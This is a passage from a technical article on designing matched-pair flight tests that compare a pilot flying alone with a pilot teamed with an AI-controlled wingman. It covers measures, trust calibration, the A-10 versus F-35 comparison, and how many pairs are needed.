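Test rules might prohibit an AI from choosing targets or flying close to other aircraft without human approval. Testers can then report the augmentation effect and say that they don't know the synergy effect. The augmentation effect is enough to decide whether to give pilots the system if the AI could never work alone in service either.

Testers who want to know whether the human's decisions help can run both the team and the AI alone in the same simulator. They shouldn't subtract the AI's simulator score from the team's score in real flight, because the result would also include the effects of any differences between the simulator and real flight.

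In a live test, a person can stay in control without contributing any judgement by approving every request that meets a written rule and otherwise intervening only for safety. The mission score is then close to what the AI would achieve alone, provided that testers report every safety intervention and the person doesn't take much longer to approve requests than the rule requires.

Testers can also let the pilot fly while the AI records what it would have done. They can then compare the pilot's and the AI's decisions in the same situation, but they can't use the recording to score the AI on the mission. If the AI had been flying and had turned left where the pilot turned right, the enemy would have reacted differently, and nobody knows how that fight would have ended.

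### Measuring the mission

Once testers have a baseline, they have to choose what to record. Wojton and colleagues list dozens of possible measures of capability, interaction and performance, and group them by whether they describe the team, the human or the machine. No flight test could collect them all. Much of what they call capability, such as the pilot's training, should stay the same within a matched pair, so testers can record it once. In every run, testers need to measure three levels: the mission's outcome, the interaction between the pilot and the AI, and the state of each.

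For an intercept mission, a good measure of outcome is the share of intruders stopped before they cross the defended line. Before the first flight, testers define what counts as a successful stop, and they later apply that definition to the recorded tracks and simulated missile results. If possible, scorers shouldn't know which arrangement flew.

This measure doesn't account for what the team used or lost to succeed. A team that stops both intruders with two missiles gets the same score as one that stops them by firing every missile it has and losing a jet. Wojton and colleagues treat task success and efficiency as separate measures for this reason, and testers should also record losses, missiles fired and time taken. The mission must also be hard enough that the pilot alone doesn't stop every intruder, because otherwise the AI can't improve the score.

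### Measuring the interaction

A practical measure of interaction is the number of times the pilot corrects or overrides the AI. Testers can count these interventions from the aircraft's logs, and an expert can watch a replay to judge whether each was necessary. A low count may mean that the AI needed little correction or that the pilot stopped watching it. Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research in which some intervention improved a team's performance but too much damaged it.

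Testers also shouldn't compare raw counts between a pilot who must approve every shot and one who only monitors. The Department of Defense advises testers to focus on the interface when the human must approve actions, and on alerts and the human's response to them when the human only monitors.

When control passes between the AI and the pilot, testers can check that the pilot knows which of them is flying and time how long he or she takes to make the first correct control input. For communication, they can measure the delay between an order and the wingman's action and count the orders the pilot has to repeat. The number of messages is a poor measure by itself, because few messages can mean either good coordination or a lost data link.

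Shared awareness is harder to observe. Wojton and colleagues define situational awareness as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In a simulator, testers can pause the mission, blank the displays and ask the pilot where the enemies are, which one the wingman is attacking and where the wingman will be in ten seconds. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records and the wingman's data. In a real jet, they would have to ask over the radio, which would add to the pilot's work.

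Agreement between the pilot and the AI can mislead because both may believe the same false radar track. Disagreement isn't always a fault either. According to Wojton and colleagues, team members can know different things as long as their knowledge fits together. A pilot therefore doesn't need to remember every aircraft the AI is tracking, and testers should ask about the facts the pilot needs for the next decision.

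### Measuring the pilot and the machine

Pilots' ratings are the usual measure of workload. The best-known questionnaire, NASA-TLX, collects six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Shorter scales are easier to use between flights, such as one by A. H. Roscoe and G. A. Ellis that Defense Acquisition Magazine reproduced in 2025. Pilots using it answer yes/no questions to arrive at a number. A pilot who could not complete the task gives a 10. One who could complete it but found the workload intolerable chooses from 7 to 9, and one who found it tolerable chooses a lower number.

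A pilot can give such a rating in seconds, but it reduces a whole mission to one number. The flight may have been easy except for the half-minute when both intruders turned and the wingman asked for instructions, and that half-minute may have decided the mission. Testers can ask for a rating for each phase. They should also check what the pilot stopped doing, because a pilot who ignores the wingman may honestly report a light workload.

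A second task gives a more objective measure. The pilot presses a button whenever a light comes on, and slower responses suggest less spare attention. However, this task adds work, and some pilots will ignore the light when they are busy while others will neglect the mission to respond to it.

Recording heart rate can supply the physiological data that the Department of Defense calls for, and it does not interrupt the pilot. But hard turns also raise heart rate, so a difference between two flights may reflect how hard the pilot manoeuvred. Eye trackers can show how long the pilot looked at the wingman's display, but not whether the pilot understood it.

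The corresponding measure for the AI is its error rate, such as the share of aircraft it misidentifies. Testers can calculate this by comparing its logs with the true identities. To find the cause of an error, they also need records of what the AI's sensors detected, how it represented the situation and how it chose its action. The Department of Defense calls the tools that collect such data "cognitive instrumentation". Engineers may be able to use them to tell a faulty sensor from bad code or inadequate training data.

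A raw error rate gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a fatal one. It also depends on which tasks the pilot gives the AI. If the AI has struggled with hard targets, the pilot may give it only easy ones, and its error rate would then fall even though its ability hadn't changed. Testers should therefore record both which tasks the pilot gave the AI and how well it performed them.

### Proposed measures for loyal wingmen

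A loyal wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that supports a crewed one, can complete its tasks and still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly beside. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024) propose five measures of this in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*.

Three of the measures concern how natural the wingman's motion is. They use its velocity, its acceleration and its jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. If *p*(*t*) is the wingman's position at time *t* and *T* now stands for the length of the mission, each measure averages a squared value over the mission:

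*M*ₙ = (1/*T*) Σ (dⁿ*p*/d*t*ⁿ)²

Here *n* is 1 for velocity, 2 for acceleration and 3 for jerk. Squaring prevents positive and negative values from cancelling out and gives sudden changes more weight. Testers would compare the results with thresholds close to human pilots' levels in the same type of aircraft.

The other two measures concern the human pilot's comfort. One is the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the mission. The other is the number of time steps with a risk of collision. A time step counts if the aircraft are closer than a set distance, for which Dantas and colleagues suggest 0.5 nautical miles in initial trials. It also counts if they are farther apart but closing so fast that they could collide within a critical time. For example, two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 600 knots could collide in six seconds.

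All five can be calculated easily from flight logs, without questioning a busy pilot. But combat often requires motion that would score as unnatural or uncomfortable. A wingman that breaks hard to avoid a missile will have a high jerk score even though the maneuver is correct. Fighters also regularly fly much closer together than half a nautical mile, so ordinary formation flying would add to the collision count with every log entry. The count also depends on the recording rate, because a log with ten entries a second produces ten times as many alerts as a log with one. Testers would need to convert the count to seconds at risk and set different distance thresholds for formation flying and combat.

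Dantas and colleagues planned to check the measures in a simulator study, in which military pilots would fly with a wingman and then rate how natural and comfortable it felt. Until someone completes such a study, the measures are reasonable candidates, but there is no evidence that they match what pilots feel. Even a good match would not show that teams win more missions when the pilot is comfortable with the wingman.

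### Trust as behaviour

Wojton and colleagues define trust in the standard way, as the attitude that a partner will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. More trust isn't always better. Calibrated trust means relying on the AI where it is dependable and not elsewhere, and testers can look for it in what pilots do.

Suppose an AI wingman proposes 100 actions during a simulator test. Experts judge 80 of them correct and 20 incorrect, and the pilot responds as follows:

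| | AI action correct | AI action incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot accepts | 72 | 5 |
| Pilot rejects | 8 | 15 |

The pilot accepts 72 of the 80 correct actions (90%) and rejects 15 of the 20 incorrect ones (75%). Testers should report both rates, because a single combined score can overstate the pilot's judgement. A pilot who accepted everything would respond correctly 80% of the time, not far below this pilot's 87%, without catching any mistakes. If 95% of the AI's proposals were correct, accepting everything would score 95%, with no improvement in the pilot's judgement.

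Measuring how often pilots catch the AI's errors requires enough errors to count, and a good AI may make very few. Testers can insert errors in a simulator, but pilots who see an error every few minutes will probably become more suspicious than they would be in service. Experts also have to judge each of the AI's proposals by what the pilot and the AI could have known at the time. Otherwise, a sensible attack that failed through bad luck would count as an error that the pilot should have caught.

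When the pilot only monitors the AI, acceptance and inattention look the same in the log because the pilot does nothing in either case. Cooley and Oswalt suggest measures that could help. They describe three levels of trust: noting a partner's information without checking it, acting on it without checking it, and letting the partner act without overriding it. An eye tracker can show whether the person looks for confirmation, and a slow response may also mean the person is checking. Their examples involve a driver and a car, but a pilot who turns to look for an aircraft the wingman has already reported is checking in much the same way.

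These levels show how much a pilot trusts the AI, but not whether that trust is warranted. A pilot who never checks the AI would show the highest possible trust at all three levels, even if the AI was often wrong. Testers need to combine these observations with a record of when the AI was right.

A questionnaire lets a pilot rate his or her trust in the wingman in a minute and explain the reasons, which logs don't record. But people don't always act on their attitudes. One pilot may express confidence in the AI and still override half of its correct actions, while another may distrust it but appear to accept everything it does because there is no time to intervene. The Department of Defense says that evaluating human-autonomy teams takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions. Testers should still use questionnaires, because a gap between what pilots report and what they do may show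 that the interface gives them too little time or information to act on their doubts.

### The case for counting only missions

A tester could reasonably count only the missions won. Air forces buy these aircraft to win missions, and a pilot who wins under a high workload is more useful than a relaxed one who loses. Cooley and Oswalt propose many measures of teamwork but agree that the team's proficiency and results are what ultimately matter. Each extra measure also adds a chance of a false finding. If testers compare two equally good arrangements on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference.

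Wojton and colleagues warned that a team can win even when its pilot keeps having to correct the AI's mistakes. For example, two teams might each win eight missions out of ten, with the pilot correcting the AI once in the first team and twelve times in the second. The second team will probably suffer more when the pilot also has a third enemy to deal with. Wojton and colleagues argue that measuring how the pilot and the AI interact can show whether a team is effective in general, beyond the task that testers observed. Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, made the same argument in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) and recommended treating the human and the machine together as the system under test.

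The example is persuasive, but neither briefing gives evidence that measures of interaction predict how a team will do in a new mission. For a matched-pair test, a sensible compromise is to choose one mission outcome in advance and use it to decide which arrangement did better. Testers can use the other measures to help explain the difference and identify weaknesses, but shouldn't use them to overturn the result. Safety is an exception, since a team that wins more often but repeatedly comes close to a collision isn't ready for service.

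Another reason for caution is that team measures are immature, as the Department of Defense admits in its 2025 guidebook. The Department criticises current methods for relying on single-use test cases that don't treat humans and machines as partners, and warns that traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss important parts of human performance in complex missions. Testers could start to develop better measures by scoring interaction in one set of missions and checking whether those scores predict the same teams' results in a harder set.

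## Making the two flights of a pair alike

When the US Navy retested mine detection on its Virginia-class submarines, it used a different mix of mines from the earlier test. A recently upgraded sonar appeared to have become worse, but analysts found no significant change when they compared the results for each type of mine separately, according to *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a collection of training material and case studies from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

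A comparison between a pilot alone and a pilot teamed with an AI-controlled aircraft can mislead if one of them meets faster intruders or thicker cloud. Testers therefore make the two flights alike in whatever they can control and assign the rest at random, so that chance differences don't consistently favour one arrangement.

### What to fix and what to leave to chance

Testers begin by listing everything that could affect the result, including things they can't control. DOT&E trains its staff to sort the list into conditions to vary on purpose, conditions to hold constant and conditions to record without controlling. The choice depends on how strongly a condition affects the result, how often it will occur in service and how hard it is to control. In a matched-pair test, a condition can also stay the same within a pair and change from one pair to the next. A plan for an intercept mission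 might look like this:

| Condition | Within a pair | From pair to pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mission, rules and definition of success | Same | Same |
| Fuel and weapons on the pilot's own fighter | Same | Same |
| Software version on every aircraft | Same | Same |
| Day or night, jamming, number of intruders | Same | Varied on purpose |
| Intruders' starting positions | Equivalent | Varied on purpose |
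| Weather | Within agreed limits | Recorded |
| Which arrangement flies first | Chosen at random | Balanced |

The test plan needs numerical limits on how much the two flights can differ. It might require both flights to start within two hours of each other, with the pilot's fuel within 200 pounds and each intruder within one nautical mile of its planned position. Without such limits, someone has to decide on the day whether the weather is similar enough, and that person may want one arrangement to win.

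The simplest rule is to use the same software version for the whole test. If a safety fix can't wait, testers should finish or discard any pair in progress, start a new set of pairs with the new version, and report the two sets separately. An AI pilot that stores information from earlier flights should also start every run from the same saved state.

Random assignment deals with the remaining influences. DOT&E gives the example of a weapons crew that fires all its short-range shots first and all its long-range shots last. The crew improves with practice, so the weapon looks worse at short range and better at long range than it is. Firing the shots in random order separates the effect of range from the effect of practice. In a matched-pair test, testers can use a random list drawn up before the first flight to choose which arrangement goes first, which version of the scenario it gets and which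 crew it faces.

Some conditions are too expensive to change at random. For example, a test team may spend a week at one range and the next week at another. It should fly both flights of each pair at the same range, a method known as blocking, so that the comparison between the pilot alone and the pilot teamed with AI remains fair. Differences in results between the ranges are harder to explain, because the crews may also have gained experience or the season may have changed.

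### When a pair is void

Before they fly, testers need written rules for events such as an airliner straying into the test range, a recorder failing or an opponent starting from the wrong place. Otherwise, it is tempting to use such an event to excuse a defeat.

Suppose the pilot alone and the team are equally good and each wins five of ten missions. The testers void two of the team's five defeats because of minor radio trouble, but don't look for reasons to void the pilot's solo defeats. They discard both flights of the affected pairs, which leaves the team with five wins out of eight and the pilot alone with an average of four out of eight. The AI then appears to raise the win rate by 12.5 percentage points, although it had no effect.

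Testers should void a run only for causes unrelated to the arrangement, such as a failure of the range's own tracking equipment. If the pilot loses contact with the AI wingman because a hard turn blocks the antenna, the run should count, since the same thing could happen in combat. Whoever decides whether to void a run shouldn't know who won. If one run of a pair is void, testers can refly it with a fresh version of the scenario while the weather remains within limits, but otherwise they lose the whole pair.

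Testers should also decide in advance which flights to drop if time runs out. When DOT&E planned a test of an aircraft's radar jammer, it listed the missions that the team could drop and the question that would go unanswered without each one. If a simulated threat broke down, the crew would switch to a part of the plan that used another threat. In a matched-pair test, testers should drop complete pairs from the least important conditions, because ten pairs are more useful than five pairs and ten unmatched flights.

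### One pilot or two

Using the same pilot in both flights removes differences in skill between pilots from the comparison. If two pilots would win 70% and 50% of missions alone, and only the better one gets the AI, then a useless AI will appear to add 20 percentage points. Assigning pilots at random makes such a gap equally likely to help either side, but the gaps average out only over many pilots.

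The drawback of using one pilot for both runs is a carry-over effect, a change in the second run caused by having flown the first. The pilot may have learned how the intruders behave, or may be tired. Working with the AI can also change the pilot's habits. After an hour with an AI wingman that watches the left side, a pilot flying alone may check that side too rarely.

The usual remedy is to alternate the order, so that half the pairs start with the pilot alone and half with the team. Let *D* be the true gain from teaming. Let *u* be the boost that the team's run gets from following a solo run, and *v* the boost that the solo run gets from following a team run. Fatigue would make either number smaller or negative. On average, testers will measure:

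- pilot alone first: *D* + *u*
- team first: *D* − *v*
- average of the two orders: *D* + (*u* − *v*)/2

The average is correct if the two boosts are equal, because they cancel out. Otherwise, part of the carry-over stays in the result, and testers may not be able to detect it from the scores alone. Suppose they measure a gain of 16 points when the pilot flies alone first and 8 points when the team flies first. The true gain could be 12, with both boosts equal to 4, or it could be 10, with a boost of 6 for the team and 2 for the pilot alone. The 8-point gap between the two orders shows that the order mattered, but it is consistent with both explanations.

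Testers can check for carry-over by comparing only each pilot's first run, which no earlier run could have affected. This compares different pilots, so it needs many of them to be precise. It is usually better to keep carry-over small from the start by having pilots practise both arrangements until their scores level off and rest between runs. A longer rest reduces fatigue but gives the weather more time to change, so a day's break is easier to arrange in a simulator than in live flight.

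Two pilots are the better choice when knowledge from the first run would spoil the second, as in a test of how a pilot reacts to an unexpected fault. They are also necessary when few pilots can fly both aircraft. A fighter pilot flies the same fighter with or without an AI wingman, so most teaming tests can use one pilot for both runs.

Even then, the pilot will have years of practice at flying alone and perhaps only weeks with the AI, and alternating the order of the flights does not correct for this difference. Testers should record how much practice each pilot has had and report whether the team's scores were still rising when the test ended.

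### Equivalent scenarios

A pilot who meets the same two intruders on the same tracks again an hour later will know where to look. The second run therefore needs a scenario that is equally hard but not identical. Testers can mirror the map so that the intruders come from the right instead of the left, or change which of them turns away first. Even small changes can affect the difficulty, since a mirrored attack may come out of the sun.

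Testers can check whether two versions are equally hard by having other pilots fly both alone in a simulator. They can also rotate the versions, so that any remaining difference affects both arrangements equally. With scenarios A and B, four pairs are enough for a full rotation:

| Pair | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot alone, A | Team, B |
| 2 | Team, A | Pilot alone, B |
| 3 | Pilot alone, B | Team, A |
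| 4 | Team, B | Pilot alone, A |

Each arrangement flies each scenario twice, once as the first run and once as the second. Testers can then assign the four pairs to pilots at random and repeat the set with new scenarios.

### Opponents who don't know

Opposing pilots may fly differently against a team that they know includes an AI than against a pilot alone. They might try harder to show that they can beat the AI, or exploit a weakness they have heard about. The comparison would then reflect the opponents' behavior as well as the team's performance.

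Testers can easily hide the arrangement from opponents when the aircraft look the same from outside. An opponent can't tell whether a pilot has the old display or the new one, and may not be able to tell whether a human or an AI is flying the wingman. Hiding whether there is a wingman at all is much harder. Testers could send up an extra aircraft that does nothing during the solo run, but it might distract the opponents and so help the pilot.

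A more practical rule is to give the opponents the same briefing before every run and let them react only to what they detect in flight. If they split up after seeing a second aircraft on radar, that is a real effect of having a wingman and belongs in the result, unlike a split they make because someone told them about the wingman before the flight. Simulated opponents make this simpler because they can follow the same programmed rules in both runs.

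### The A-10 and F-35 comparison

A US test of two crewed aircraft in 2018–19, which involved no AI, shows how hard it is to carry out a matched-pair plan. The test compared the A-10C, a slow, armoured attack jet, with the F-35A, the stealth fighter due to replace it. Congress had ordered the comparison and barred the Air Force from retiring A-10s until it was done.

The pilots flew close air support (attacking enemies near friendly troops), airborne forward air control (directing other aircraft's attacks), and combat search and rescue missions. Testers mainly measured how long each step took, such as finding a target or coordinating a rescue. The A-10 and F-35 flew 69 sorties and 117.5 hours in all, according to The War Zone's *A-10 Vs F-35 Close Air Support Flyoff Report Finally Emerges* (2023), which describes a heavily redacted copy of the official report.

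The approved plan called for matched pairs, each with one A-10 sortie and one F-35 sortie. The test team left out some planned sorties and didn't complete all the pairs, and the A-10s flew more close-air-support and forward-air-control sorties than the F-35s. Testing also stopped for months because A-10s had to deploy for combat, as Defense Daily reported, and the last third took place in March 2019. A break like this does little harm if both flights of each pair come before it or both come after it.

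The two aircraft had different pilots, with different backgrounds. Sandboxx's *F-35 versus A-10 showdown revived as new documents come to light* counts 19 A-10 pilots and eight F-35 pilots. The A-10 pilots had flown mostly A-10s, while much of the F-35 pilots' experience was in other aircraft, mainly the F-16 and A-10. F-35 pilots weren't required to train for some of these missions, so for most of the trials the testers used F-35 pilots who had already qualified for those missions in the A-10 or another aircraft. Robert Behler, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, told Congress that "training really matters", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Finishes F-35, A-10 Comparison Testing* (2019).

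In one of the few unredacted results, A-10 pilots reported a significantly lower workload than F-35 pilots in forward air control. The A-10's cockpit may be better suited to the job, but the A-10 pilots had also practiced it more in their own aircraft. A comparison between different pilots can't easily separate these explanations.

Pilots talked to controllers on the ground almost entirely by voice, although the A-10 could normally exchange digital messages and video with them. The War Zone suggests that the testers wanted to put the two aircraft on equal terms, since the F-35 had fewer digital links. Sandboxx attributes the restriction to radio problems. DOT&E's report acknowledged that the limitation probably slowed the A-10 in close air support and forward air control.

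### The dispute over the results

DOT&E defended the test as adequate to compare the two aircraft in a limited set of realistic conditions, with samples large enough for its conclusions. It said the gaps "do not detract from the value of the data" for the measures it used. The test had no ground troops, but DOT&E said this did not invalidate its conclusions either, according to Defense One's *The A-10 and F-35 competed in close air support tests years ago*. DOT&E conceded that future tests of these missions might need a more dynamic and realistic setting.

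The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog that sued the government to obtain the report, was much more critical. In its *F-35 and A-10 Close Air Support Flyoff Report*, POGO argues that a test without ground troops was hardly a test of close air support. The targets sat in open desert, where pilots could easily spot them from high altitude. The aircraft released practice weapons on only one day, so officials judged the other attacks from cockpit video and reports from pilots and people on the ground. POGO says this gave officials room to manipulate the results. It also objects that the F-35 pilots who had previously flown the A-10 were not typical F-35 pilots.

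POGO isn't neutral, since it had lobbied for the test and campaigned to keep the A-10. However, the official report confirms many of the facts POGO relies on, including the absence of troops, the choice of pilots and the simulated weapons. These facts show that the scoring left room for bias, though not that anyone manipulated the results. Scorers who didn't know which aircraft had flown would have been a good protection against bias.

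DOT&E's defence is also incomplete because a large sample reduces the effect of chance but can't correct a comparison in which one aircraft flew in easier conditions. Analysts can sometimes adjust for missing pairs if they know the conditions of every flight, but in this test the team didn't record how far each aircraft was from the target when it calculated the target's position. A-10 pilots usually flew closer, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy, but DOT&E couldn't measure how much. The released text doesn't name a winner, and without the redacted sections, outsiders can't tell how serious the other gaps were.

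### Matching too much

Some of the A-10's disadvantages in its tests against the F-35 came from treating the two aircraft equally. POGO's *Close Air Support Fly-Off Farce*, published during the tests in July 2018, examined the schedule for four days of flying. Both aircraft got one hour over the target, though POGO says the A-10 can stay more than twice as long. The A-10 carried only 400 of its possible 1,174 cannon rounds, while the F-35 carried its full 181. To imitate low cloud, testers imposed a ceiling of 10,000 feet for part of each session. POGO argued that real cloud is often as low as 1,000 feet, where the A-10's armour and agility would help it most. These details come from the schedule and from unnamed sources, and they may not apply to the rest of the test.

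Testers over-match when they equalise a feature that belongs to one of the arrangements, which removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. A long stay over the target is one reason to send an A-10, so a test that ends after an hour misses some of its value. The choice of conditions also put the F-35 at a disadvantage. DOT&E left out the most dangerous air defences because the A-10 wasn't designed for them and other tests of the F-35 would cover them, but Behler said the F-35 had a big advantage in those conditions.

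Equal limits can still be right for a narrower question. If both aircraft have an hour and the same weapons, the test shows which one uses them better, but not which would help the troops more.

When a pilot flies once alone and once with an AI wingman, the main danger is that testers will require the same tactics in both flights. A fighter pilot alone has to use radar to find the intruders, and the radar signal can reveal the fighter's position. With an AI wingman, the pilot can send the uncrewed jet ahead with its radar on and follow with the fighter's radar off. Suppose the pilot alone wins 40% of missions and the team wins 70% with this tactic. If testers require the pilot to fly the same route and use the fighter's radar in the same way in both flights, the team might win only 50%, and the testers would report a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 30.

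Testers can decide which features to match by asking which would differ in service between a pilot flying with an AI-controlled wingman and a pilot flying alone. The weather and the enemy's starting position wouldn't, so testers should match them. The pilot's route, use of radar and firing distance probably would, so testers should let the pilot choose them and record the choices. The lone pilot needs the same freedom, because having to fly the team's plan without the wingman would make the baseline unfairly weak.

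In a test of the Apache attack helicopter described in DOT&E's case studies, crews flew with and without support from a human-operated drone. The plan had 32 missions, two for each combination of helicopter model, drone support, day or night, and attack or reconnaissance. The crews flew only 28, and the mix of mission types was uneven. Of the 15 missions with a drone, 12 were attacks, compared with six of the 13 without one. Mission type made no detectable difference to the scores, so this imbalance may have done little harm.

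Five of the 15 missions with a drone were complete failures, and none of the 13 without one were. This was partly because the drone sometimes distracted the pilots or gave them little useful information. Preparation also mattered. In one successful mission, the crews spent 45 minutes on the ground identifying targets before takeoff. A later mission failed after starting from a quick reset without that advance information.

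Both crews in a matched pair should have the same 45 minutes. A crew with a drone can spend that time studying its video, while a crew without one uses maps and radio reports. That difference is part of the effect being measured. But if the crew with the drone gets 45 minutes and the other gets ten, any benefit of the extra time will look like a benefit of the drone.

### When the two flights diverge

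A sceptic might object that no two air battles can be alike. If the pilot turns left in one run and right in the other, the intruders respond differently, and after a minute the flights have little in common. DOT&E reached a similar conclusion about mock ground battles in its case study of the Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle. Such battles have far more sources of variation than testers can control, and human decisions limit how closely anyone can repeat them.

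The two flights of a pair need only start the same way and follow the same rules. Any later differences come partly from the arrangement being tested and partly from chance. If the AI wingman finds an intruder early and the pilot attacks from a new direction, that difference is an effect the test is meant to detect. Chance doesn't favour either arrangement, and its effect shrinks as testers fly more pairs.

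Opponents can follow rules instead of a fixed path. For example, an intruder might turn away whenever a fighter comes within 20 miles and otherwise continue towards the defended line. Its route may differ considerably between the two runs even though its rules are the same. A fixed path would make the routes more alike, but an intruder that never reacts could make a clumsy attack look as good as a clever one.

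Testers also should not select only the pairs that stayed similar afterwards. If they kept only pairs in which the pilot detected the intruders at the same distance in both runs, they would discard every pair in which the AI wingman's radar gave an earlier warning, and the results would miss much of the wingman's value. For the same reason, the rules for voiding a pair should never depend on how the fight developed.

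The more the two runs of a pair diverge, the less pairing reduces the noise and the more pairs the test will need. In the Apache test, the helicopter model, drone support, light and mission type together explained only about 20% of the variation in mission scores. Much of the rest may have come from sources that DOT&E listed as noise, such as crew skill, fatigue and weather. Using the same crew in both runs would remove some of that variation, but not the part due to luck in a particular fight.

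### Covering many conditions

Another objection is that flights are scarce, so flying the same conditions twice seems wasteful when the aircraft must also work at night, under jamming and against larger formations. Seven such conditions with two settings each make 128 combinations, and flying each combination with both arrangements would take 256 flights.

The two flights of a pair have to match each other, but conditions can vary between pairs. Testers can fly one pair by day, the next at night and a third under jamming. A training example from DOT&E compares a new missile with an older one in 16 shots. Range, altitude and speed have two settings each, which makes eight combinations. Each missile flies every combination once, which gives one matched pair per combination.

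In the two most difficult conditions, all four shots missed by about 40 units, and the two missiles' misses differed by less than two units. In the other six conditions, the misses ranged from about 1 to 27 units. If testers had fired the new missile mostly in the difficult conditions, it would have seemed much less accurate than it was. With both missiles fired in every condition, the new missile's average miss was 17.1 units and the older missile's was 18.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

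Testers don't need to fly every combination of conditions. *Applications of Modern Statistical Techniques to Operational Testing* (Avery, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians planned the F-35's air-support tests to cover seven conditions with only a fraction of the full set of runs. The plan could still estimate how the most important conditions affected one another. A matched-pair test can also use a fraction of the combinations, as long as both arrangements fly each one included.

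Spreading flights across conditions also reduces precision less than might be expected, because the flights can be analysed together. In another DOT&E example, testers measured detection range in 12 runs, three in each of four conditions. Analysing all 12 together made the estimate for each condition 25–50% more precise than using its three runs alone. This works if the results vary by about the same amount in every condition. Putting all 12 runs in one condition would have given a still more precise estimate for that condition, but no estimates for the other three.

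With only one pair per condition, testers can't tell whether a surprising result is real. If the team does badly in the only pair flown under jamming, the jamming may have confused the AI, or the pilot may have had a bad day. It is therefore sensible to repeat the few conditions that matter most to the decision and fly the others once. For the next Apache test, DOT&E proposed a tightly controlled phase that would repeat all eight combinations of three conditions: how good the crew's information was, how early it arrived and how many threats there were. A separate demonstration phase would follow.

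## How many pairs are needed and how to analyse them

The number of pairs a test needs depends on how small a gain the testers want to detect and how much the difference between the two flights varies from pair to pair. Good matching reduces that variation, sometimes enough to halve the number of flights.

### What pairing gains

Suppose testers time how long a pilot takes to intercept an intruder, alone and with an AI-controlled wingman. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the times, which measures how far they typically fall from their average, and suppose it is the same for both arrangements. The variance is the standard deviation squared. If different pilots fly the two arrangements in unrelated missions, the difference between a solo time and a team time has a variance of *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*². In matched pairs, the variance of the difference is:

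2*s*²(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation within pairs. It is high when a slow solo flight usually goes with a slow team flight, and zero when the solo time does not help predict the team's time.

In this example, *r* is also the share of the variance that comes from things the two flights have in common, such as the pilot's skill and the difficulty of the mission. If *s* is 40 seconds and *r* is 0.6, the variance is 1,600. Shared causes account for 960 of this, and causes that differ between the flights, such as luck, account for the other 640. Subtracting one time from the other cancels the shared part and leaves 640 from each flight, or 1,280 in total. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 36 seconds, compared with 57 seconds without pairing.

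Researchers also use pairing to compare AI language models, because they can give two models identical questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If A scores 50% this year and B scored 60% last year, B may have had easier questions. The same gap is better evidence that B is more able if both took the same exam. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimated that two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points to rule out chance without pairing, and by about 8 points with it.

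When *r* is near zero, pairing does not help because there is no shared variation to cancel. This happens if chance determines most mission results, or if testers match conditions that hardly affect them. In the Apache helicopter test, the planned conditions explained only about 20% of the variation in scores, so matching on those conditions alone would probably give an *r* of 0.2 at most.

### Sizing a timed test

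Testers next choose *d*, the smallest gain worth detecting, and the risks of error they will accept. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size *d*, known as 80% power. The approximate number of pairs is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*s*²(1 − *r*) / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. To detect a gain of 20 seconds in the example, testers need 7.85 × 1,280 / 400 = 25.1 pairs, which rounds up to 26 pairs or 52 flights. Without pairing, they would need 63 flights for each arrangement, or 126 in total. The saving depends heavily on *r*:

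| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 102 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 76 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 26 |

The formula treats the variation as known, but testers have to estimate it from the same flights, which adds about two pairs in this example. The size of the gain they want to detect affects the number of pairs even more than the correlation does. Detecting a gain of 10 seconds instead of 20 takes four times as many pairs.

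*Efficiency of an electronic device in controlling tracheal cuff pressure* used the same calculation to plan a medical comparison between an automatic device and manual care. The study needed 22 patients per group if each patient received only one kind of care. If each received both, it needed only 22 × (1 − 0.2) patients, rounded up to 18, assuming a correlation of 0.2.

They cautiously assumed a correlation, *r*, of 0.2, which is sensible because a small trial gives only a rough estimate of *r*. If ten simulator pairs give a correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. A test sized for 0.6 would be far too small if the true value were 0.2.

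Even a test with many sorties can yield few pairs for each mission. The comparison between the A-10 and F-35 had 69 sorties, which could have made at most 34 pairs, or about 11 for each of the three missions. If times varied as much as in the timing example, 11 pairs would give 80% power only for gains of about 30 seconds or more. The War Zone found no further justification in the released text for the official claim that the samples were large enough.

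DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) recommends power analysis for deciding how much testing is enough. In *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019) agree that statistics can size a particular test with known aims, but say that no single approach can determine how much testing is enough overall. They also criticise an old rule of thumb that a reliability test should last three times the required average time between failures. The rule carries high risks of a wrong decision, and most testers who use it haven't knowingly chosen those risks.

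An air force also can't tell from power analysis whether another ten pairs are worth the cost, which can be hard to establish. Wojton, Avery and Simpson report that estimates of the cost of operational testing for one air-launched decoy ranged from $10 million to $54.8 million, depending on the source and which costs were included.

After the flights, testers subtract the team's time from the solo time in each pair and average the differences. Suppose the average saving over 26 pairs is 22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true savings reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 7 to 37 seconds. The team is probably faster, but the saving could be trivial or large. A team that never intercepts the intruder has no time to subtract, and dropping such flights would make whichever arrangement fails more often look better than it is. Analysts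 can instead use survival analysis, which counts such a flight as lasting at least as long as the time allowed.

### When the result is success or failure

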